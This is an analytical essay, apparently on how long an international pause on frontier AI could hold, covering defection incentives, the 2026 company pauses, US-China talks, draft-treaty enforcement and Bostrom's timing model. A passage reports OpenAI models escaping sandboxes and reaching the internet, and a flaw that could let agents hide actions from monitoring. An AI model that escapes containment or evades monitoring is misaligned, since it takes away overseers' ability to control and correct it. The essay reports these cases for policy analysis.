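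Some evidence also supports the opposite prediction, that a pause can face its most serious challenge after a generation of stability. Japan left the Whaling Commission 33 years after the moratorium took effect, the order to repeal the supersonic ban came after 52 years, and Trump's order on nuclear tests came after 33. New technology and a wish to lead the world in it prompted the supersonic order, and suspicion of rivals prompted the nuclear one. Both reasons would also apply to a pause on AI.

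### Limits of the comparison

Ten cases are a small sample, and they weren't chosen at random. Barnett picked several to illustrate his two types, and people tend to remember the moratoria that lasted or caused a public argument. If five forgotten moratoria had survived four years and then collapsed around their eighth, including them would raise the later annual chance of ending from zero to about 3%. At that rate, a pause would have only about a one-in-five chance of lasting fifty years.

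The cases also cover at most 53 years, so we can't infer from them whether a pause could last for centuries. Several applied to only one country or one source of funding, so work on the technology could continue elsewhere.

Breaking these moratoria never promised a reward like the one Barnett expects from advanced AI, which he thinks could make a single country richer than the rest of the world combined. The people they restrained could usually use a substitute, such as ordinary airliners, other sources of electricity or computer models of bombs. The long moratoria are a reasonable guide to how an AI pause might last if advanced AI is worth far less than Barnett expects. If he is right, governments have never tried to hold back anything of comparable value.

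A single breach could also do more harm under an AI pause than under these earlier moratoria. The whaling moratorium can work even though three countries still hunt, because whale populations can recover while a few hundred animals die each year. He Jiankui's experiment affected a handful of children and gave China no power over anyone else. If one laboratory built an uncontrollable superintelligence, an AI pause would have failed completely, even if every other developer had kept to it.

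## The case that pressure to resume would grow

A pause on frontier AI may hold back far larger benefits than earlier moratoria did, and those benefits could grow every year. If they do, the pressure to resume would increase the longer the pause lasted.

A pause lasts only if every government that could build frontier AI keeps deciding to maintain it, whichever party is in power and whatever it suspects the others of doing. If one major government resumes, the others have to choose between following it and falling behind, so a single decision to resume could end the pause everywhere.

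### How a pause could end

Stein-Perlman's article for AI Impacts lists the ways in which a ceiling on training compute might suddenly disappear:

- It expires, and the government doesn't renew it.
- Its exit condition comes true.
- The government repeals it because attitudes have changed, whether towards the dangers of AI, its benefits or the effects of the ceiling itself.
- The government repeals it out of alarm at a rival's progress. Stein-Perlman called this a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.
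- Another part of the government overturns it, most likely a court that finds it illegal.

A pause with no end date can't expire, but the other four ways it could end remain. If each independently had a 2% chance of happening each year, the pause would have about an 8% chance of ending in any given year and would probably not last ten years.

Growing pressure could make all four ways of ending a pause more likely. An impatient government can accept weaker evidence that scientists have met a safety condition. Companies will spend more on legal challenges as the forbidden work becomes more valuable, though courts should still decide only what the law says. Changing attitudes and alarm at a rival would affect governments directly.

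A pause in only one country would face these pressures first. Stein-Perlman thought very strict American rules might cause the leading companies to try to move abroad. If they couldn't, they might soon fall so far behind that the rules hardly mattered, unless the rules became worldwide or the government quickly repealed them.

### Why the reward for defection could rise

A lead in AI is worth more when nobody else is advancing. In 2026 the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and its competitors are working to catch up. If a government secretly trained a much better model during a worldwide pause, its rivals would have to find out, decide to resume, and then rebuild teams they had let go.

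Suppose, for illustration, that a lead is worth the same amount for every month it lasts. If one party defected in the first year of a pause, the others might need three months to catch up. After ten years of restraint, they might need two years. The reward for defecting would then be eight times as large, even if the technology itself had become no more valuable.

Cheaper computing would let a defector make a larger jump in capability. It would also give the defector more chips for the finished model, so it could run more copies at once, in business or in designing weapons. Other countries' armed forces would have spent years planning for AI of a known capability.

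Companies would feel commercial pressure as well. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that some startups that buy from Anthropic and OpenAI were uneasy after the two companies promised to slow down. Under a worldwide pause, these customers could not switch to a faster-moving supplier, but they could still lobby for the pause to end.

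The reward for breaking the pause might not keep rising. Cheaper chips would also make the permitted models more useful, so those models might provide part of what the forbidden ones offered. A defector might struggle to find researchers with recent experience. And if superintelligence would be enormously valuable from the first day of the pause, the pressure to resume would start high and might not change much. In that case, surviving the first few years would be some evidence that the pause could last.

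### When cheating pays

A government or company that is tempted to cheat has to weigh what it would gain undetected against what it would lose if caught. Call the gain G, the loss L and the chance of being caught p. Cheating is a bad bet if the expected loss, p × L, is greater than the expected gain, (1 − p) × G. Rearranged, the party complies if

p > G / (G + L)

The table shows how this threshold moves as the gain grows. **The numbers are illustrative, and only the ratio between gain and loss matters.**

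| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if caught (L) | Chance of being caught must exceed | Loss needed to keep the threshold at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 25% | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 40% | 60 |
| 60 | 30 | 67% | 180 |

The 32% threshold in Gan's example of two rival countries comes from the same rule, with a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 1.5.

A treaty that works at first can therefore fail later even if its inspectors remain just as effective. Suppose the gain from cheating undetected starts at 10 and doubles every five years, while the loss from being caught stays at 30 and the chance of being caught stays at 50%. Cheating becomes worthwhile when the gain passes 30, after about eight years. This would happen sooner if cheaper training also made secret projects harder to find.

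Members could respond with heavier penalties, which are easier to impose on a company than on a country. A company can lose its business, and under the British bill its staff could go to prison for life. Other countries could impose sanctions on a great power or, under the MIRI draft, use force against it as a last resort, but they might hesitate to attack it if it has nuclear weapons.

For such a country, the main loss from being caught might be that everyone else resumes too. The size of that loss depends on how much the country values the pause. If its leaders came to value the pause half as much, the loss might fall from 30 to 15. If the gain from violating the pause undetected were 60, they would then comply only if the chance of being caught exceeded 80%.

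Real leaders don't calculate this precisely, and they can only guess at the chance of being caught. Some would keep a promise even when the inequality implies they would gain by breaking it, because they fear a war or want other countries to trust them on other matters. Others might break a promise because they wrongly expect to get away with it.

### If superintelligence would kill its builders too

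The inequality assumes that a country would benefit from building superintelligence first. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, that country's people would die with everyone else. A government that believed this would see nothing to gain from building it, and would comply with a pause even if nobody was monitoring it.

Most governments would be less certain than that. Suppose a government values the prize at 60 and counts a catastrophe as a loss of 600. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that its superintelligence would cause the catastrophe, the expected gain from building it is 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 600, or −6, so it has no reason to cheat. At a 5% chance, the expected gain is 27. With a penalty of 30, it would then comply only if the chance of being caught was above 47%, assuming that if inspectors caught it, they would do so before it finished.

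Even a fairly low estimate of the danger can keep a government in the pause, but a fairly small drop in that estimate can lead it to leave. The estimate needed to keep it in the pause also rises as the prize grows. In this example, a government stays out of the race without any inspections as long as it puts the chance of catastrophe above about 9%. If the prize doubled to 120, that threshold would rise to about 17%, and a government that had put the chance at 10% would now be tempted to race.

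A government that fears superintelligence has much less reason to hold back if it expects a rival to build one anyway. Holding back would not protect the government, and by going first it might at least build the system more carefully than the rival would. For this fear to sustain a pause, governments therefore have to share it, and each has to be fairly sure that the others do.

Even people who are very worried about superintelligence accept this reasoning. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes the position of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, the group would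 want the United States to resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

The AI Futures Project argues that an American pause should become indefinite only if China joins. A judgement that China was racing could end the pause, even if that judgement was mistaken.

#### How quiet years could weaken the belief

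Suppose someone thinks advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and expects dangerous AI to cause a serious incident in one year out of five. After ten years without an incident, they might conclude that the probability of danger has fallen from 50% to about 10%.

That conclusion would be wrong if a pause had been in force. Systems that nobody is allowed to build can't cause incidents, so we should expect ten quiet years whether or not the danger is real. The person should still put the probability at about 50%. But voters and ministers may not reason this way, and a politician who wants to resume can point to the quiet years and say the fear was exaggerated. Many of the officials who dealt with the incidents of 2026 would also have retired by then.

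Fear might last longer if existing models kept causing problems, or if researchers found clear signs of deception in them. Research could equally give people good reasons to be less afraid, which is how a conditional pause is supposed to end. But the danger for advocates of a pause is that people will become less afraid without that research.

### Company pauses and pledges in 2026

In its June 2026 call for an option to pause, Anthropic described the incentive to defect quietly as "enormous", because a developer that continued while the others stopped could take the lead. The company also thought training runs would be much easier to hide than missile silos, according to the Los Angeles Times.

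Anthropic, which describes itself as unusually cautious, promised in 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous. Earlier in 2026 it weakened that promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It explained that policy had shifted away from safety and towards competitiveness and economic growth.

#### OpenAI's two stops

Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause lasted two weeks, although its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

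In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

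OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. One weakness described in the review could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

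#### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that the delay would last until at least January and that no security incident had prompted it. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones.

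The delay will last at least six weeks and could last longer. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional people to safety and security work, including some who led capabilities work. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented all these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides when its safety work is good enough. It kept releasing products, with new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

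In the same October commentary, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. Anthropic also warned investors in its October share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors. Investors don't seem to have minded the new delay, since the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day.

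#### Why these pauses are weak evidence about a treaty

The companies in these cases stopped while their rivals carried on, so they lost part of their competitive position each week. Under a treaty that everyone kept, no company would fall behind by complying, and much of the pressure to restart would disappear. These cases therefore don't show that developers would be unwilling to stop for more than a few weeks under such a treaty.

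OpenAI's pause in September also had a purpose that its engineers could achieve in days. The company chose the condition for resuming, judged for itself when that condition was met, and broke no rule by restarting. A pause under a treaty that required proof that superintelligence was safe would last much longer, even if every member were eager to resume, because nobody could provide the proof that quickly and other governments would have to accept it.

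An 11-day pause is also too short to show whether pressure grows over the years, because in that time chips hardly become cheaper and researchers don't leave the field.

A treaty could also be more fragile than a voluntary pause in one respect, because a member that cheated while everyone else had stopped could gain a much longer lead than a company could in 2026. The company cases involve no such cheating, so they don't show whether the greater reward for cheating would outweigh the relief from open competition. They do suggest that companies will make some sacrifices for safety, and that the public may not learn of a restart until weeks later.

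### Washington's refusal to slow down

President Trump has opposed a slowdown mainly because he fears losing to China. On 13 September, the day after Amodei called for slower progress, he said he was worried about giving up America's edge and that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He accepted that AI needed some regulation but didn't say what it should be. That month he also told a Los Angeles audience by telephone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

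Trump's tone softened after the Democrats won the midterm elections in November. He told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails and was willing to work on them with Democrats. But The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* reports that he rejected any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position". Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* quotes his reason: "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

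Trump was firmer at a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. He told them that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

Trump believes that the United States is ahead, but he still refuses a slowdown because he fears China. That fear would probably be stronger in a country that had already stopped and then received reports that China had not. However, he objects to restrictions that bind only the United States, and he says China has none. A treaty that verifiably bound both countries would remove that objection, though perhaps not his dislike of international regulation.

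Trump's views are also limited evidence about a pause that might last for decades. His term ends in January 2029, and a later president could be more afraid of AI than of China. A president could also negotiate a pause and then be succeeded by someone who thought the danger was a hoax.

Amodei gives a similar reason for opposing a pause, although he takes the risks far more seriously. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and that developers can build it safely. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this. He and pause advocates therefore disagree partly about how dangerous AI is, and compliance with a treaty would depend on beliefs about that danger.

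### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about the dangers of AI, but neither government has said they are discussing a halt to its development. At their Washington summit in late September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold what the White House calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November.

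The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgement in command. He said they had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Both countries, he said, should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

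Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day as Trump's speech against controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency said Xi had proposed working together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

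None of these reported agreements limits how large or capable a model either country may train, and none provides for inspections. The incident channel could still make a future pause a little more stable. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstanding, and a government that can ask about a suspicious event has less reason to assume the worst. Otherwise, unproven suspicions, like those about Chinese nuclear tests, could end an AI pause. But the channel depends on each country reporting its own incidents, so it would do little to expose a project that either country wanted to hide.

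Access to chips remains a source of conflict. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions may slow China's AI development, but they could also make a pause less attractive to China. A pause agreed while the United States was ahead would preserve its lead, and a country that expects to stay second has more to gain from abandoning the pause.

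Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027. A quarrel over tariffs or chips could therefore interrupt the dialogue before it addresses limits on training.

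## Whether enforcement could keep up with cheaper AI training

A pause could become harder to enforce each year, even if every government wanted to keep it, because the cost of training an AI system to a given level of ability keeps falling. If only a few of the richest companies could afford a project at the start of a pause, a university might later be able to afford it, and eventually so might one person with a home computer. Inspectors would then have far more people to watch.

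The cheaper chips and better methods that create the overhang also lower the cost of training a given AI, and their effects multiply. If computing costs half as much and methods need half as much of it, training the same AI costs a quarter as much. These savings help anyone who breaks the pause, even if nobody ever lifts it.

### Barnett's figures from 2023

Barnett argued in 2023 that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost around $1 million at the time. He based this on the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the human brain's computing power. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs roughly 10²⁴ in its first thirty years.

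With present methods, 10²⁴ FLOP is not enough to train a model that can do everything a person can. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than that, according to Scher and colleagues, and none of them had reached that level. But people learn from far less data than AI models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods are possible.

Barnett also doubted that governments could solve the problem by making chips expensive. The price of computation had halved every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, if an international ban raised chip prices tenfold, they would return to their old level in about seven to ten years. This assumes that chips would keep improving at the old rate, but the ban would shrink the market that pays for the improvements.

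### How fast the cost could fall

Scher and colleagues relied on a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, which found that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level fell by a factor of about three each year, with a margin of error from roughly 1.8 to 5.3. Barnett cited an estimate for image recognition that works out to a factor of 2.5 a year, also with wide uncertainty. Barnett's halving time for chips means that a dollar buys 1.26 to 1.41 times as much computing each year. Belrose's figure is 1.32.

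Suppose methods improve 3 times a year and computing per dollar improves 1.3 times. The cost of a given AI then falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3 = 3.9 each year. A project that costs $1 billion has to become 1,000 times cheaper to cost $1 million, and the time this takes is

ln 1,000 / ln 3.9 ≈ 5 years

If restrictions cut the two rates to 1.2 and 1.1, the cost falls by a factor of only 1.32 a year, and the same drop takes about 25 years. **The restricted rates are assumptions, because no government has tried to slow AI research in this way.**

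| Yearly improvement in methods | Yearly improvement in computing per dollar | Years for $1 billion to become $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 5 |
| 3 times | 1.1 times | 6 |
| 1.2 times | 1.3 times | 16 |
| 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 25 |

Slowing improvements in chips alone gains less than a year, while slowing improvements in training methods alone gains about ten years. A pause that restricted only hardware would therefore do little to slow the fall in training costs.

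The first row depends on which estimates we use. The drop from $1 billion to $1 million would take more than eight years at the slowest rates above and less than three and a half years at the fastest.

These figures also cover only the cost of computing. A project needs data and skilled staff as well, and the first group to reach a new level of ability usually pays for many failed experiments. Nobody knows what superintelligence would cost to train. If the price started at $100 billion instead of $1 billion, it would fall to $1 million in eight and a half years at the faster rates and in about 41 years at the restricted ones.

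### The limits in the MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft agreement is meant to slow both trends and monitor existing chips. It measures groups of chips in H100-equivalents, a unit named after an Nvidia chip common in AI data centres.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Training a new model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
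| Training a new model | Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| Owning a cluster of AI chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Registration, and monitoring in a declared facility |

The ban on new models starts at a tenth of the threshold in the American bill. Scher and colleagues chose a level below where they expected AI to become dangerous, to allow for better training methods.

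To get approval for a medium-sized training run, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give inspectors access to its data and estimate how much computing the run will use. Both American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

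The limit on chips is consistent with the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that escapes monitoring, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so someone could train a small model on them unobserved, but reaching the ban at 10²⁴ operations would take about two years.

### Whether the limits could tighten in time

As methods improve, a fixed limit on computing permits more capable AI every year. The technical body that runs the agreement would test models trained under the limits to see how much they had improved. If waiting would be dangerous, its director-general could immediately lower the limits on computing, reduce the cluster size at which monitoring is required, or widen the research ban.

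Such a change would last only 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto approval. The same veto power makes the agreement hard to repeal. If the council deadlocked, the pause would formally remain in force while the systems it allowed became steadily more powerful.

#### Example

Suppose the council wants to keep the most capable legal model at its original level. If training efficiency triples every year, the council will have to lower the ban's threshold to about 10²² FLOP after four years, a size that needed no approval when the agreement began. If efficiency grows 20% a year, the threshold will reach that level after 25 years.

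The threshold for monitoring chips has to fall as fast as training methods improve. It would go from 16 H100s to one in two and a half years at the faster rate of improvement, or in 15 years at the slower one. Chips would also get cheaper. If methods and chips both improved at the faster rates, then after four years the smallest cluster that needs monitoring would cost $2,000, about as much as a good gaming computer. At the slower, restricted rates, this would take about twenty years.

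Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning. They wrote that if methods kept improving at the historical rate, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and that it was unclear whether anyone could monitor them. Their low starting limit would delay the problem. If dangerous AI needed a hundred times more computing than the limit allowed, the council could wait about four years at the faster rate, or 25 at the slower one, before it had to start lowering the limit.

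### The chips that already exist

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running permitted models, so a country that broke the agreement would already have the hardware it needed. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against destroying them because the world would lose the benefits of today's AI, and because they thought governments could track the chips instead.

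Large clusters are fairly easy to track because they use so much power. One H100 chip uses about as much as an average American home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of around 10,000 chips, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. The draft's appendix therefore sets a timetable that starts with the largest clusters.

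| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | When authorities should have found such clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Except with the very largest clusters, authorities would find the chips at about the time the owner could finish a forbidden training run. That leaves little room for error, and more efficient training methods would leave even less. With methods three times as efficient, 1,000 hidden chips could train an equivalent model in four days instead of 12. The timetable also conflicts with the draft's article on chips, which gives countries 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips into a declared facility.

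In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) said that small data centres would be hard to find. He worried that the United States and China might each set some chips aside for a secret project before inspectors arrived, and a long negotiation would give them more time to do so. He hoped that most owners would obey the law, since chips in these quantities mostly belong to companies, and that employees would report any owners that didn't.

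The draft offers asylum to such whistleblowers and lets a country request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the whole Executive Council has to approve each inspection, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own soil. The two most important members would therefore depend largely on their own spies and satellites for evidence against each other.

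#### Watching what the chips do

Inspectors would also have to check that registered chips run only permitted work. One method is for inspectors to restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips have to exchange far more data to train a large model together than to answer users' questions, so under this restriction people can still use existing models but can't easily train a large new one.

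Scher said research on these checks was at an early stage, and that this method could weaken if developers learnt to train models on scattered chips. The draft would ban research into that kind of training. If inspectors could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

Monitoring could also improve over time. Scher and colleagues cited an estimate that chips that can securely report their own use would take two to five years to develop. Inspectors could then monitor these chips remotely, which would make a wider search less expensive. Remote monitoring would not help with older chips that nobody had found.

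In Gan's model of an agreement between two countries, growing computing power kept shortening the time a cheat would need. Another clause addresses this problem by letting the council cap the number of AI chips that factories make each year, while allowing enough to replace old ones. The cap would also need American and Chinese consent.

### Whether anyone could police research

The calculation depends most on slowing improvement in training methods to 1.2 times a year, which is also the hardest restricted rate to achieve. Factories and data centres are large and few, but a researcher can think of a better training method anywhere and test it on a few chips. Barnett pointed out that much of this progress comes from small experiments and openly published ideas.

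The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Members could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations.

Scher and colleagues think restricting research that makes AI training cheaper is feasible because few people can advance frontier AI. They estimated that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Most want to keep their jobs and stay within the law. A ban on publishing and funding would also slow those who carried on in secret, because they could no longer build on one another's results.

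These numbers cover the people who lead the field now. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some basic training in the subject. Scher and colleagues admitted that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might be able to develop a different kind of AI, and that a government could easily hide or overlook such a project.

They pointed to American law on nuclear secrets as a precedent. It makes some information secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person doesn't work for the government. But the United States started restricting nuclear research when that research was largely a government project, whereas AI researchers have published their methods for years, and a ban can't make people forget them. Scher also noted that American courts have never settled whether such secrecy rules are constitutional.

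**AI that does research.** Tracking a few thousand people would achieve little if AI systems did most of the research. Inspectors would then have to check whether anyone was using an existing model to invent better methods, which Scher called a much harder problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues found it unclear whether existing models could contribute much. Models have improved since, and developers already use them in research. If a pause began after AI could do this work well, inspectors would have to police the use of models as well as their training.

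Research also progresses unevenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. If someone made and leaked a discovery of that size during a pause with restricted rates, the 25 years in the example would shrink to about 18, and inspectors might have little warning.

### Countries outside the agreement

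As training gets cheaper, more countries could afford a frontier project, including some that never joined the pause. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another developer might catch up in a couple of years.

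The coalition's main advantage is that very few companies make advanced AI chips. In a reply to critics, MIRI noted that American firms design most of them and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all the processors. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could stop selling chips and equipment to everyone else and stop outsiders from renting its chips over the internet for forbidden work.

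Countries that joined would get access to monitored chips for permitted uses. Those that stayed out could face sanctions, and if they tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or seize their hardware.

MIRI expects the chip stock of a country outside the coalition to shrink as chips break down or become obsolete, but better training methods could make up for the loss. Suppose the country loses a fifth of its chips each year. If methods become 1.2 times as efficient each year, what it can achieve with the remaining chips stays about the same. If they become 3 times as efficient, it more than doubles each year. MIRI acknowledges that progress outside the coalition might cancel the coalition's advantage in computing, but thinks this would take a country with few chips "many years". That seems reasonable if the country has to make its own discoveries, but less so if researchers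 inside the coalition leak theirs.

Cheaper training also makes it harder to threaten a country that breaks the rules. Other governments can watch a data centre the size of a small town and, if necessary, disable it. If the same project fitted into an ordinary office, they might not know where it was.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging comparison. It has probably kept the number of nuclear powers low, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired nuclear weapons outside it, North Korea after leaving the treaty and despite heavy sanctions. The world has survived those four failures, but Scher and colleagues think even one would be too many for an AI agreement.

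### How long the scheme could hold

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They did not estimate when it would fail. They want it to last as long as necessary, potentially decades, but wrote that this "may not be practical" because nobody can predict how well the enforcement would work.

Barnett was more pessimistic. He thought keeping an indefinite pause for more than a few decades would probably require worldwide surveillance, though he was uncertain. Both views are compatible with the example in which enforcement has to cover home computers after about twenty years, but that example assumes the research restrictions work well. If they fail and costs keep falling at the faster rates, enforcement has to cover home computers in about four years.

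Supporters of a pause need it to last only until somebody solves alignment. The invented odds used earlier put the chance of that at 20% within five years and 50% within twenty. With those odds, effective limits on research would raise the chance of solving it before enforcement fails from less than 20% to about 50%, so enforcement could still fail first.

A late start would make this more likely. At the faster rates, the cost of training falls as much in one year without restrictions as in about five years with them. If governments spend two years negotiating while research continues as usual, they lose roughly ten of the years the agreement might have gained. MIRI called this one of the greatest challenges and urged governments to start building the coalition now.

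Governments could also abandon the agreement before cheaper training makes it unenforceable. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project elsewhere against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Cheaper training makes a secret project more plausible, whether or not one exists.

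## Whether a very long delay would cost more than it saves

If enforcement worked and a pause lasted as long as its members wanted, people would keep dying of diseases that superintelligence might have cured. About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 620 million over ten years, though nobody knows how many of them superintelligence could save, or how soon.

A pause would also hold back economic growth. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that stopping AI would cut off the source of nearly all growth. A reader replied that growth would still pass 5% a year if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, because people would keep finding new uses for it, such as robotics. The reader also thought growth above 10% was close to inevitable as things stood. If growth were 5% a year with the pause and 10% without it, the economy after twenty years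 would be about two and a half times as large without the pause, though the paused economy would still have grown by a factor of 2.7.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom tried to work out how long a delay would be worth the lives lost during it. He compared launching superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. A better surgeon may become available later, but the patient may not live that long.

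### Bostrom's timing model

The model counts only people alive now and estimates how many more years they can expect to live. Bostrom assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If a launch succeeds, medicine stops ageing, and everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and lives about 1,400 more years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.

In the simplest version, the only choice is between launching now and never launching. If the risk of failure is *p*, launching now gives people more expected years when

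(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

In the fuller version, the world can wait while researchers make superintelligence safer. The model then needs five quantities:

- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, 1/40 or 2.5%.
- *m*₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1400 or about 0.07%.
- *p*₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
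- *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction *g* each year, *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), so a fall of 10% a year gives *r* ≈ 0.105.
- *t* is the length of the delay in years.

After *t* years, a share e^(−*m*₀*t*) of today's population is still alive, and the risk of a launch has fallen to *p*₀e^(−*rt*). The average number of years that people can expect is

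*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

The first term is the time people live while they wait. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it succeeds, and the 1,400 years that follow. The best delay, *t**, is the one that makes *E*(*t*) largest:

*t** = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

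Under this formula, the best policy is to wait until the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) and then launch. Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than another year of ordinary deaths takes away. Bostrom's model therefore supports a conditional pause whose exit condition is that level of risk.

#### Example

Suppose a launch today has a 50% chance of killing everyone and research cuts that risk by 10% a year. The rule is then to launch when the risk falls to 0.0243 / 0.130, or about 19%, which takes 9.4 years.

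| Delay | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Average expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| 28 years | 3% | 50% | 700 |
| 50 years | 0.3% | 29% | 430 |
| 100 years | Almost none | 8% | 150 |
| For ever | None | | 40 |

In this example, waiting 28 years is about as good as launching immediately with a 50% chance of extinction, and any longer delay is worse. A government that insisted on reducing the risk to 1% would have to wait 37 years, which would leave people with an average of about 570 expected years instead of 910.

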